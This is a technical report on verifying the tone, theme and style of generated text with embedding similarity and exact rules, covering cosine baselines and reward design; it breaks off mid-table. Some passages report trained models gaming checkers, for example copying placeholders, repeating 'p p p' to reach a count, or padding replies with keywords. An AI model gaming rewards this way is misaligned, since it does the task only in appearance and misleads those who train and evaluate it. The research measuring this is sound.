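# Embedding similarity as a check on the tone, theme and style of generated text

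## How does one check a text by embedding similarity?

Embedding similarity measures how alike two texts are. A learned model, the encoder, turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions, and a short formula turns the angle between two vectors into a score. Programmers use these scores to search and sort documents, and people who build or test language models also use them to check what a model has written. They pick a reference, such as a story they know to be cheerful, and accept a new text if its embedding is close enough to that of the reference. The score is a measurable proxy for the property they care about, in this case cheerfulness.

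A program can check two of the demands in the request "Write a cheerful story about the sea in exactly 100 words, without commas." It can split the text at the spaces and count the pieces, and it can search for commas. A program like this, which decides by a fixed rule whether a text meets a stated requirement, is an exact verifier. Theme and tone are harder to check. A story can be about the sea without using the word, and "nobody on board was happy" contains the word "happy" but isn't cheerful. Readers judge theme and tone without much trouble, though not unanimously, but nobody has a short rule for either. Tone, theme and style are soft properties in this sense.

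Commercial tools offer both string checks and similarity checks. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a service that marks model output automatically. The service includes a string check that returns 0 or 1 and a text-similarity check with a pass threshold that the user sets. The similarity check can compare embeddings of the output and a reference answer, but OpenAI allows this option only for evaluating a model, not for training one. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders* describes the same two checks. OpenAI is now withdrawing its graders, but anyone with an encoder can rebuild the similarity check in a few lines of code.

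### From words to vectors

Encoders build on an old idea in linguistics, the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Harbour" and "port" both occur near "ship", "quay" and "tide", so a program can detect their similarity without a dictionary by tracking which words occur near which others. It gives each word a vector and adjusts the vectors until words with similar contexts lie close together. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018) uses a well-known set of such vectors, GloVe, which has 300 numbers per word and comes from about 42 billion words of web text. Differences between word vectors also carry information. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as that between "king" and "queen", so king − man + woman gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

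A checker needs vectors for whole texts. The simplest method is to average the word vectors, but the average ignores word order, so "the storm spared the ship" and "the ship spared the storm" get the same embedding. Sentence encoders are designed to improve on this. They use a language model to compute a vector for each word that depends on the surrounding words, then reduce these vectors to one for the whole text.

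Sentence encoders became useful when they were trained on pairs of texts. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, started from BERT, a language model that was already good at judging how similar two sentences are, but had to read both at once. To find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way, BERT has to process 49,995,000 pairs, which Reimers and Gurevych put at about 65 hours on one graphics processor. If each sentence has its own embedding, the model runs only 10,000 times, in about five seconds, and the comparisons take a hundredth of a second. An embedding check also takes little compute, because the user embeds the reference once and each new text needs only one run of the encoder and a little arithmetic.

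BERT's own vectors worked poorly as embeddings. Reimers and Gurevych compared several methods on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and measured how well each method's ranking of the pairs matched the human ranking (1 is a perfect match). BERT's first output vector, which programmers often used as a summary of the sentence, reached 0.29 on average. The mean of all its output vectors reached 0.55, and a plain average of GloVe word vectors beat both with 0.61. A model of the same size reached 0.75 after training on sentence pairs.

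For that training they used about a million sentence pairs. People had marked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Two copies of the network with identical weights turned the sentences into vectors u and v, a small classifier tried to predict the label from u, v and the differences between them, and each mistake led to a small adjustment of the weights. Reimers and Gurevych also trained on triplets: an anchor text a, a text p that should lie near it and a text n that should lie further off. The quantity to minimise is

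max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + ε, 0),

where ‖a − p‖ is the distance between the embeddings of a and p. It falls to zero once p is nearer to the anchor than n is, by at least the margin ε. In one experiment a and p came from the same section of a Wikipedia article and n from a different section, so the network learned to put sentences on the same narrow subject together.

An encoder's training examples determine what closeness between its embeddings means. *Sentence-BERT* shows this with subject matter. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) describes a multilingual encoder, paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2, that learned to place a sentence and its translation at the same point. This training rewards the encoder for discarding the difference between Danish and English. Most widely used encoders are general-purpose and trained mainly to place texts with similar meaning close together,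 so they may well discard some of the differences in wording that make up a style. A style embedding is instead trained to place texts written in a similar way close together, whatever they are about.

The basic design has lasted, while the training data have grown. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026) describes the progression from *Sentence-BERT*, through models trained on very large collections of loosely matched text pairs, to present systems that mix many tasks. Some of these systems also accept instructions. *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026) lets the user state the embedding's purpose before the text, such as marking it as a web search query, so one text can have several embeddings. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), a current multipurpose encoder, covers images and sound as well as text, and users can save space by cutting its vectors to 256 numbers with little loss on the standard tests.

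### The cosine, and three invented stories

To compare two embeddings a and b, most checks use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The dot product a · b is the sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … over all the numbers in the two lists, and ‖a‖, the length of a, is the square root of a · a. The result is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors make no difference. (Real encoders tend to use only part of this range, so a raw value of 0.8 means little until one knows what unrelated texts score.)

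Breuer and Meyer (2024), in *Focusing on Students, not Machines*, a thesis on automatic grading, give 768 to 4,096 as the usual number of dimensions. Three are enough to see what can go wrong. Suppose an encoder gave each text just three numbers. The first says how much the text is about the sea, the second how cheerful it is (with gloom below zero) and the third how much it is about an office. The reference is a cheerful sea story at (3, 1, 0). Two new stories arrive, a gloomy one about the sea at (3, −1, 0) and a cheerful one about an office at (0, 1, 3). All three vectors have length √10, so the cosines with the reference are

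gloomy sea story: (3·3 + 1·(−1) + 0·0) / 10 = 0.8

cheerful office story: (3·0 + 1·1 + 0·3) / 10 = 0.1.

The check needs a threshold, the score at or above which a text counts as having the property. With a threshold of 0.5, a check for tone passes the gloomy story, which lacks the wanted tone, and fails the cheerful office story, which has it. The first error is a false acceptance and the second is a false rejection. If the check had been for theme, the same scores and threshold would have given the right answer for both stories.

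Changing the threshold does not fix the tone check. At 0.9 both the gloomy story and the cheerful office story fail, and at 0.05 both pass. The gloomy story has the higher score, so any threshold that passes the cheerful one also passes the gloomy one. In general, changing a threshold only replaces one kind of error with the other, and it can't correct scores that rank the texts in the wrong order.

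If the request was for a cheerful story *about the sea*, the office story should fail, and a threshold of 0.9 works for these two stories. But it wrongly rejects a sea story with less sea and much more cheer, at (2, 3, 0), whose cosine with the reference is 9 / √130, or 0.79. This story meets the request better than the gloomy one but scores slightly lower. The sea takes up most of the reference vector, so differences in the amount of sea affect the score as much as differences in mood. It is better to check each of the two soft demands separately.

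A real embedding consists of hundreds of unlabelled numbers. If the encoder registers tone at all, the information is usually spread over many of them and mixed with other information, so one cannot simply read "cheerfulness" off a single coordinate. One can, however, choose what to compare the text with.

### What to compare the text with

When a text is compared with a single reference, everything in the reference affects the score, including its subject, setting, names, length and mood. This suits tasks where the wanted text is more or less fixed in advance. OpenAI recommends its similarity check for cases where experts have written model answers in paragraph form. A single reference is a poor choice for a story, because thousands of quite different texts would satisfy the request.

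The user can instead embed a descriptor, a word or phrase that names the property. OpenAI's *Zero-shot classification with embeddings* tests this on 925 Amazon food reviews, 789 with four or five stars and 136 with one or two. The program embedded the words "positive" and "negative" and passed a review if its cosine with "positive" was higher than its cosine with "negative". It wrongly accepted 8 per cent of the negative reviews and wrongly rejected 13 per cent of the positive ones. With "An Amazon review with a positive sentiment." and its negative counterpart as descriptors, the rates fell to 4 and 5 per cent. OpenAI attributes part of the gain to a different type of embedding, but the code uses the same model both times, so the gain must have come from the wording.

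These results are good, but the test was easy. OpenAI had left out the three-star reviews, which a reader would hesitate to classify, and it tried the second wording on the same reviews as the first. Overall accuracy also makes the one-word descriptors look better than they are. They got 87 per cent of the reviews right, but a program that called every review positive would have got 85 per cent. The two error rates are much more informative, since the always-positive program has a false acceptance rate of 100 per cent.

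A descriptor is short and general, unlike the text being checked. Averaging the embeddings of several example texts gives a reference that is more like that text. If the examples share a tone and differ in everything else, averaging keeps the tone and partly cancels the rest. Ten cheerful stories about the sea would be no better than one, because averaging would keep the sea theme too. In the three-dimensional case, the average of the cheerful sea story and the cheerful office story is (1.5, 1, 1.5). Both stories have a cosine of 0.74 with this average, and the gloomy sea story has 0.47, so the order is now right, although the gap is not large.

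The remaining method uses examples without the property as well as examples with it. Subtract the average of the former from the average of the latter, and the result is a direction, or axis, that leads from gloomy to cheerful. Scaled to length 1, this axis v gives every text e an axis score, the dot product e · v, which says how far along the axis the text lies. With the two sea stories as examples,

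(3, 1, 0) − (3, −1, 0) = (0, 2, 0), which scales to (0, 1, 0).

The sea no longer affects the scores, because both examples had the same amount of it. Both cheerful stories now score 1 and the gloomy one scores −1, so a threshold of 0 classifies all three correctly.

| Story | Cosine with the reference text | Cosine with a descriptor at (0, 1, 0) | Cosine with the average of two cheerful stories | Axis score |
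|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, sea (the reference) | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Gloomy, sea | 0.8 | −0.32 | 0.47 | −1 |
| Cheerful, office | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 1 |

The descriptor does as well as the axis in the table only because the example places the word "cheerful" exactly on the cheerfulness dimension. Grand and colleagues tested on real word vectors whether one end of a scale is enough. They had people rate the members of nine categories, such as animals, cities and sports, for features such as size and danger. To build the size axis, they took three words for each end (large, big, huge; small, little, tiny) and averaged all nine differences. Over 52 combinations of category and feature, positions along the axis had a median correlation of 0.47 with the human ratings. The median was 0.18 with the "more" end alone and 0 with the "less" end alone. Plain cosine or straight-line distance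 to either end did worse still. OpenAI's review check subtracted the cosine for one descriptor from the cosine for another. This amounts to an axis score along the difference between the two descriptor vectors, which may be part of why the check did well.

An axis built from a handful of words is still a rough measure. The nine size differences were far from parallel. Across all the features in the study, a single difference had an average cosine of only 0.53 with the mean of the other eight for the same feature. Correlations in the main test ranged from 0.94 for first names rated by gender to −0.15 for cities rated by cost. Researchers have mostly responded by using more words or building more axes. *SemAxis* (2018) offers 732 axes, built from pairs of antonyms that a majority of paid raters accepted as opposites. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses ten pairs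 per axis and applies the method to the word vectors inside language models.

*Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2025) measures the tone of whole sentences along an axis built from examples. The examples came from Danish hymns, Andersen's fairy tales, Hemingway and Sylvia Plath, and people had rated how positive each sentence was. The axis ran from the mean embedding of 168 clearly negative sentences to that of 204 clearly positive ones. The encoder was the multilingual one mentioned above, trained to put translations at the same point, which helps one axis work for both Danish and English. The method assumes that anything unrelated to sentiment averages out as noise.

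An axis can go wrong when that assumption fails, as the invented stories show. Suppose the only gloomy example is an office story at (0, −1, 3). The axis from it to the cheerful sea story is (3, 2, −3), which reflects sea and office more than mood. Scaled to length 1, it gives the gloomy sea story 1.5 and the cheerful office story −1.5, so the check makes its original mistake again and rates the gloomy story as more cheerful. Adding examples does not help if all the cheerful ones are about holidays and all the gloomy ones are about work. Differences in length can affect an axis in the same way. The essay *Getting creative with embeddings* describes a writing app with a sad-to-happy axis built from a few examples at each end, and says that its scores might be biased by sentence length.

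In a follow-up, *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) found that neutral sentences sit somewhat to one side of the axis between negative and positive ones, so the three groups form a bent shape. They describe the assumption that tone follows a straight line as approximate. For a checker, this makes a middling score harder to interpret than a high or low one.

### Comparing tokens, and comparing whole collections

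The methods so far compress a text into one vector. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) keeps a separate vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), computed in its context. It matches each token in the reference to the token in the new text with the highest cosine similarity, then averages these similarities to get the recall R. Matching in the other direction gives the precision P, and the final score is 2PR / (P + R). Token vectors are meant to correct a flaw in older measures that count shared words. In the paper's example, where the reference is "people like foreign cars", those measures score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the correct paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

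The usual way to turn BERTScore into a pass-or-fail check is to set a threshold, as *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) does for answers to factual questions. BERTScore can also serve as a training signal. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reward a model partly for replies whose tokens match those of a reference line of dialogue. But BERTScore still needs a reference text, so it has the same problem with free stories as the single-vector comparison.

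Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, make that objection to reference-based measures in general, because an open-ended prompt has many good continuations. Their own measure, also called MAUVE, compares a whole collection of human texts with a whole collection of machine texts. It embeds every text, sorts all the embeddings into clusters and counts what share of each collection falls into each cluster. It then compares the two lists of shares with mixtures of the two and gives a single score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more alike the collections are. The score drops if the model writes things people would not write, or if it never writes some of the things people do. Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 generated texts for each setting they tested. A developer could use MAUVE to find out whether a model's sea stories, taken together, resemble those of human writers,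 but not to judge a single story.

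## What can an exact rule check, and what does it miss?

An exact verifier needs neither an encoder nor a reference text. It always returns the same result for the same text and takes very little computation, and a user can trace a failure to its exact cause, such as a single comma. Developers use these verifiers to test whether language models follow instructions. They also use them in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

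IFEval, a benchmark (a standard test) from 2023, has 541 prompts with requirements of this kind, such as writing more than 400 words or using a given keyword exactly three times. A program marks the replies without help from people or another model. The two usual scores are the share of individual instructions the model followed and the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports 80 and 73 per cent, respectively, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

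IFBench followed in 2025 with 58 new constraints, to see whether models that do well on familiar rules can also follow unfamiliar ones. Often they can't, even when the rules are easy to check. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, tested the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on both benchmarks. It met every requirement in 85 per cent of IFEval's prompts but only 36 per cent of IFBench's.

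Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *SEIF*, train a model on instructions that get harder as the model improves, and they list 24 kinds of requirement that a rule can check. The list covers words and letters, length and layout, formatting, language and punctuation, and special patterns such as a postscript. Here are four of them, applied to the sea story and written in the programming language Python:

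| Requirement | Rule in words | Rule in Python |
|---|---|---|
| No commas | The comma character does not occur | `"," not in text` |
| Exactly 100 words | Splitting at blank space gives 100 pieces | `len(text.split()) == 100` |
| "Lighthouse" exactly twice | Ignoring capitals, two of the runs of letters are "lighthouse" | `re.findall(r"\w+", text.lower()).count("lighthouse") == 2` |
| Ends with "Safe home." | After removal of blank space at the end, the last characters are "Safe home." | `text.rstrip().endswith("Safe home.")` |

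Even these rules involve choices. "The lighthouse-keeper's wife" has three words if the program splits at blank space, but the pattern in the third rule finds five, because it breaks at the hyphen and the apostrophe. A story that ends with "Safe home!" fails the last rule. Some entries on the list are less exact than they look. For instance, a program usually has to estimate statistically whether a reply is in Danish, and it can get a short text wrong.

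### Hard and soft requirements

Ren and colleagues call a requirement hard if a rule can verify it and soft if no rule-based method can. Their 25 soft types include theme and stance, emotional tone, genre, the style of an author such as Shakespeare, suitability for an audience such as six-year-olds, and speaking in a role such as Confucius, which are also soft as this report uses the term. But the soft list also contains word counts, paragraph counts, all-lowercase text and JSON (a strict format for data), and all four are on the hard list too. It is therefore safer to look at each requirement than to rely on its label.

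Weng and colleagues divide requirements between code and a language-model judge more consistently. In their system, a language model extracts the explicit requirements from a prompt and turns them into code only if a program can check them from the surface of the text. Code checks lengths, counts, required or forbidden strings, and formatting, while the judge assesses everything that depends on meaning. Weng and colleagues state that the code cannot verify facts, reasoning, or whether a reply suits the situation.

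Their results fit this division. They added code checks to three versions of their judge and tested them on RewardBench v2, which measures whether a scoring method ranks good replies above bad ones. Scores in the category for precise instructions rose by 2.7 to 5.2 points. In the other five categories, which include factuality, mathematics and safety, no score changed by more than 0.3 points.

Whether an exact rule can check "style" depends on what the word covers. Guo and colleagues let scripts check format and length, and leave writing style and coherence to a language model. Other researchers treat length and layout as part of style and check them with code. A script can easily count headings, but the count is little help in judging whether a story sounds like Mark Twain. So a reader who sees that a system "verifies style" needs to know which features it measures.

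A requirement that an exact rule could check is sometimes checked by a less exact method. Ren and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a reply meets each requirement, and one of the examples in the model's instructions is a ban on commas. On a test set of 400 examples labelled by people, the model was right about 73 to 74 per cent of the time. The set included questions harder than whether a reply contains commas, so this figure doesn't show how well the model finds commas. But one line of code can check for commas without error, so there is no reason to accept any errors from a model.

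### What "exact" means

An exact verifier's verdict follows from its rule. If the rule forbids commas and the program works as intended, any text with a comma fails. However, the rule may not fully capture the request. A rule against commas is nearly the same as the request to write "without commas", but an exact rule for "about the sea" is not that close to the request.

Suppose a programmer writes this rule: a story is about the sea if it contains at least two of the words "sea", "ocean", "ship", "wave", "tide", "sailor" and "harbour". The program can apply the rule without error and still get both of these openings wrong:

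- "By noon Martin was lost in a sea of invoices, and a wave of complaints was on its way." This passes, although the story is about an office. It is a false acceptance.
- "Gulls followed the trawler past the last buoy, and Anna licked the salt from her lips." This fails, although any reader would place it at sea. It is a false rejection.

A program that searches for strings of letters instead of whole words finds "sea" in "research" and "ship" in "leadership", so a memo on leadership research would pass a check for a sea theme. Matching whole words fixes this but misses plurals such as "ships" and "waves" unless the programmer adds them.

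The programmer can also add "trawler" and "salt" to the list so that Anna's text passes. But each new word lets through more texts like Martin's, and requiring three words instead of two shuts out more texts like Anna's. A similarity threshold involves the same trade-off, because an exact rule for a soft property is also only a proxy. Unlike with a similarity score, anyone can read the list and see why a text passed. But the programmer must think of "trawler" in advance, whereas an encoder may already place it near "ship".

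A reply can also satisfy an exact rule without doing what the user wanted, even when the request looks purely formal. Guo and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, like <<title>>. A simple checker looks for a pair of double brackets, so it passes a reply that contains only "<<title>>". To measure how often trained models do this, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions and searched the replies for known tricks: copied placeholders, lists with empty entries, copied section markers, and repetition such as "p p p" to reach a required count. They found such tricks in 14.53 per cent of cases. The figure fell to 7.60 per cent when they added a check during training, in which a language model judged whether the reply did what the user wanted. The search used fixed patterns, so it could count only tricks that somebody had already thought of.

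### Correct answers that fail

Mathematics should suit exact rules, because a problem usually has one right answer. A typical verifier compares the final answer in a model's solution with the known answer, using hand-written rules about which expressions are equal. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) measured how often such verifiers misjudge answers.

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four collections and had language models write two solutions to each, for a total of 8,000. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, then labelled each solution by whether its answer agreed with the known answer. Because these labels could be wrong, the researchers compared 1,000 of them with human judgments. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance).

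Huang and colleagues ran three widely used verifiers on solutions by one strong open model, and more than 99 per cent of the answers that passed were correct. But the verifiers also rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average, including 22 per cent on the difficult Skywork-OR1 collection and over 40 per cent on a collection of general science questions.

Most of the trouble comes from form. In a geometry problem 0.5π and 90° can be the same angle, and "3 hours" is the same length of time as "180 minutes", but a verifier has to have a rule for each such equivalence. Programmers can keep adding rules, though they are unlikely to foresee every case. Huang and colleagues also found that false rejections increase as the models that write the solutions get stronger. Their explanation is that only strong models solve the harder problems, and these tend to have answers that the rules handle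 badly. A verifier that worked well on last year's model may therefore do worse on this year's. (A language model can recheck the rejected answers, but some models in that role accept nonsense that the model in training learns to produce.)

These errors occur even where everyone agrees on what a correct answer is. Rules for theme or tone must allow for many more acceptable forms, so there is little reason to expect them to reject fewer good texts.

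### Wrong answers that pass

Huang and colleagues tested solutions that models had written in the ordinary way. Unusual replies can expose a different kind of error. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied fuzzing to three kinds of verifier. Fuzzing means running a program on many odd inputs to find where it fails. One kind of verifier checked answers to simple arithmetic, another checked tool calls (the JSON commands a model uses to operate other software), and the third tested short pieces of code.

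Ray wrote two versions of each kind of verifier, one with deliberate bugs and one stricter, and ran both on the same cases. The bugs were ordinary programming mistakes. The faulty arithmetic verifier accepted a reply if its first number was right, even if the reply went on to give a different answer. The faulty tool-call verifier checked that the required fields were there but not what they contained. The faulty code verifier gave credit to a program that merely printed the expected result. Ray repeated the test ten times with different samples of cases.

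| Task | Wrong replies per run | Passed by the faulty verifier | Passed by the strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic answers | 120 | 83% | 0% |
| Tool calls in JSON | 500 | 87% | 0% |
| Short programs | 100 | 56% | 0% |

Ray planted the bugs and then generated the kinds of reply that would trigger them, so these percentages do not estimate how often verifiers fail in practice. The zeros deserve some caution too, because Ray wrote both the strict verifiers and the cases. The experiment does show that a small mistake in a verifier can let many wrong replies through, and that a small repair can stop most of them. When Ray required the arithmetic answer to follow a marker such as "Final answer:", wrong replies that passed fell from 100 of 120 to 28. A tighter limit on rounding errors removed the rest. For tool calls, the most effective repair was to check the values in the fields.

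Ray also tested math-verify, an existing library and one of the three verifiers in Huang and colleagues' study. It passed all 40 correct replies and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Each of those 10 had the right value in its prose, but not in the form Ray required for a final answer. Whether math-verify was wrong to pass them depends on the request. A teacher might accept such a reply, but a program that expects a marked answer could not use it.

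A stricter verifier, built on the algebra library SymPy, passed none of the 60 wrong replies. However, it could read only 76 of all 100 replies, while math-verify could read 90. A third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls in its test because it could not read any of them. It would also have rejected a correct call in the same format. A low false acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the test also includes good replies.

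Ray recommends this kind of test before training a model on a verifier's results. It works equally well for rules about text. For the sea-story rule, a tester would try "research", "a sea of invoices", a bare list of the seven words, and a few stories that never name the sea.

### Small programs written by a language model

Writing rules by hand for every prompt takes a lot of work. Jiang, Wang and colleagues automate it in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (January 2026). Their method, RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), uses a language model to derive simple checks from a good reply to each prompt. The language model does this once, before training, and only the checks run during training.

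For style, the language model reads the reference reply and writes three to six short true-or-false Python functions, with weights that add up to 1. Its instructions are to check features such as length, number of paragraphs, lists, headings and bold type, and to allow small variations. For a 100-word sea story, the functions might require 80 to 120 words (weight 0.5), three paragraphs (0.3) and no headings (0.2). A new story with 95 words, two paragraphs and no headings would get a style score of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

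The content score uses keywords. The language model lists the key points that a reply to the prompt should cover, then picks out words and short phrases from the reference that express each point. For each key point, a program compares the sequence of keywords in the reference with the sequence in the new text:

score = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer sequence.

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of keywords that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other keywords come in between. Suppose the reference has "lighthouse", "storm", "keeper". A story with "storm", "lighthouse", "keeper" shares two keywords in the right order and scores 2/3. A story that repeats the reference sequence three times shares all three keywords, but its own sequence has nine, so it scores only 3/9. The content score is the average over all key points, and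 the final reward is the average of the content and style scores. When there are several reference replies (Jiang and colleagues used three), the program takes the best match for each key point.

They trained several models on 10,000 prompts and compared them on five benchmarks that test instruction following and open-ended questions. Most of these benchmarks use a language model as a judge. The table gives the average score for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that had not previously been trained to follow instructions.

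| Training method | Prompts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6 |
| Imitating reference replies word for word | 10,000 | 26.7 |
| Imitating reference replies word for word | 100,000 | 30.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 |
| RLVRR | 10,000 | 31.1 |
| RLVRR without the style score | 10,000 | 28.3 |
| RLVRR without the content score | 10,000 | 18.1 |

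The lead over imitation with ten times as many prompts is small, but RLVRR also beat the learned reward model by about two points on the larger models in the study. The content score was useful because it took account of keyword order and penalized extra keywords. When Jiang and colleagues replaced this formula with the plain share of keywords that appeared, the model started to write very long replies to fit in more keywords, and the average dropped to 17.8, slightly lower than with no content score.

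The checks also add little training time. A training step took 121.56 seconds with random rewards, which need no checking, and 122.42 seconds with RLVRR, or 0.71 per cent longer. The learned reward model added 8.28 per cent. Jiang and colleagues put the cost of preparing the references, keywords and functions for the 10,000 prompts at about 21 dollars.

They also used embedding similarity, but only to analyse the results. On prompts from the training set, the mean cosine between a reply and its reference was 0.84 for RLVRR and 0.85 for word-for-word imitation. On new prompts, it was 0.78 for RLVRR and 0.76 for imitation. They take this as a sign that RLVRR generalises better, but the differences are small.

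The method relies on the language model to write sensible checks. To catch bad ones, Jiang and colleagues run the checks on the reference and drop a prompt if the reference scores below 0.7 on both content and style. This removes plainly broken checks but not those that are too narrow, because the reference will always pass a function that accepts only texts almost identical to it.

The method is weakest at checking tone. The style functions check measurable features, and Jiang and colleagues say that the content score captures tone implicitly. Their experiments do not test this separately, and there are reasons to doubt it. The language model is instructed to pick keywords that stand for core facts, concepts or entities, so it is unlikely to choose words that carry a mood. In the lighthouse example, a story in which the keeper dances through the storm and one in which he drowns in it can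 contain the same keywords in the same order. If they also have the same length and layout, they get the same reward.

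## What does the similarity score measure?

In the invented example, two stories that both featured the sea but differed in mood had a cosine of 0.8, and the reader could see this from the three numbers behind each story. A user of a real encoder sees only the 0.8, which has no fixed meaning such as "80 per cent similar". With some encoders, 0.8 is far above what two unrelated sentences get, and with others it is below that level.

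### A sum over many dimensions

When two embeddings have length 1, their cosine is their dot product, a sum with one term for each dimension. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) examined the individual terms in such sums. They rescaled GloVe word vectors so that all 300 dimensions varied equally, then rotated them to get axes with recognisable subjects. The rotation didn't change the cosines, because it preserves angles. "Ultraviolet" and "light" had a cosine of 0.485. An axis for words about the spectrum contributed 0.296, one for chemistry 0.030 and one for boxing 0.014, presumably because "light" is also a weight class. "Ultraviolet" and "spacecraft" had a cosine of 0.260, more than half of it from an axis for space.

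Cosine similarity sums over all the dimensions of two embeddings, so the score doesn't show what two words or texts have in common. Adding "not" may reverse a text's meaning but barely change the score. Dimensions with larger values also count for more, so the score depends on the scale of each dimension, and some training methods don't fix that scale.

### When training leaves the scale free

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies cosine similarity in recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. Its models are linear and simple enough to solve exactly. Each user and each item, such as a film, has a vector, and the dot product of the two vectors is the user's predicted interest in the item.

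Take a user at (4, 2) and two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 4 + 2 = 6 for one film and 4 − 2 = 2 for the other. The films are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Now double the first number of every film and halve the first number of every user:

user: (4, 2) becomes (2, 2)

films: (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1)

predictions: 2·2 + 2·1 = 6 and 2·2 − 2·1 = 2

cosine of the films: (2·2 − 1·1) / (√5 · √5) = 3/5 = 0.6.

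The predictions haven't changed, so we can't use the data on what users watched to choose between the two versions. Yet the films have gone from unrelated to fairly similar. In general, stretching the first dimension of the films by a factor s gives a cosine of (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), which is 0.8 when s = 3 and −0.6 when s = ½.

The general argument takes one line. Let X be the table of which user watched which film. Training looks for two matrices A and B such that XABᵀ comes close to X; the rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the film vectors. For any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, which stretches or shrinks each dimension separately,

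(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ.

The stretching cancels in the predictions. It does not cancel in the cosine between two films, which uses only the rows of BD⁻¹.

Training normally includes a penalty on large values, and the form of the penalty decides whether D stays free. Steck and colleagues compare two common forms, where ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries and λ sets the strength:

1. minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
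2. minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²).

Formula 1 penalises the product ABᵀ, which stretching doesn't change, so the cosines are arbitrary. Formula 2 penalises users and films separately. In the small example, the squares add up to 24 before stretching and 18 after, so this penalty favours the stretched version. Training with formula 2 therefore produces a single set of cosines, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best measure of similarity.

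The arbitrary cosines can be strange. If formula 1 has as many dimensions as there are films, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different films a cosine of exactly 0, so each film resembles only itself. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, and trained models with 50 dimensions. Three reasonable scalings of the same trained model gave very different similarities between the items.

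One remedy they suggest is to train on cosine itself, which developers of sentence encoders often do. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tests 19 encoders, ten of which were trained this way. Stretching a dimension would change the cosines being optimized, so the scale is no longer arbitrary. A sentence encoder also usually computes both vectors with the same weights, whereas the recommender has separate user vectors that can shrink to compensate for the stretching.

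The argument does apply to embeddings trained alongside another component that can offset changes in their scale. In principle, this includes the embeddings of Reimers and Gurevych, who trained their sentence encoder with a classifier. If one dimension of every sentence vector is doubled and the classifier's weights for that dimension are halved, the predicted labels stay the same. Their embeddings still matched human ratings well, so a scale that training leaves undetermined isn't necessarily harmful. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because developers apply different penalties to different layers, but their proof covers only linear models. Their argument is a good reason to ask how an encoder was trained, but only a weak reason to distrust cosine similarity in general.

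Training on cosine also doesn't give a score of 0.8 a fixed meaning. The triplet method, for instance, only requires matching texts to be closer to the anchor text by a set margin than non-matching texts are, so both can have high cosines with the anchor.

### What unrelated texts already share

Many encoders give all texts a large component in common. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a common part c and an individual part x:

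e₁ = c + x₁ and e₂ = c + x₂.

To keep the algebra short, let the individual parts all have length r and lie at right angles to c. Then e₁ · e₂ = ‖c‖² + x₁ · x₂, and both embeddings have squared length ‖c‖² + r². If t is the cosine between the individual parts, the score is

cos(e₁, e₂) = (‖c‖² + r²t) / (‖c‖² + r²) = b + (1 − b)t, where b = ‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + r²).

For unrelated texts, t is about 0, so the score is about b, the baseline. For example, the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) share only the 2 that every text would get, and their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. Subtracting the common part (2, 0, 0) from both reduces the cosine to 0.

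Parupudi measured the average cosine between random pairs of texts for each encoder. The last column below gives rough estimates of the t that corresponds to a score of 0.8, calculated from the simplified formula with this average as b, not measured.

| Encoder | Trained on cosine? | Average cosine of random pairs | t behind a score of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | Yes | 0.018 | 0.80 |
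| BGE-large | Yes | 0.308 | 0.71 |
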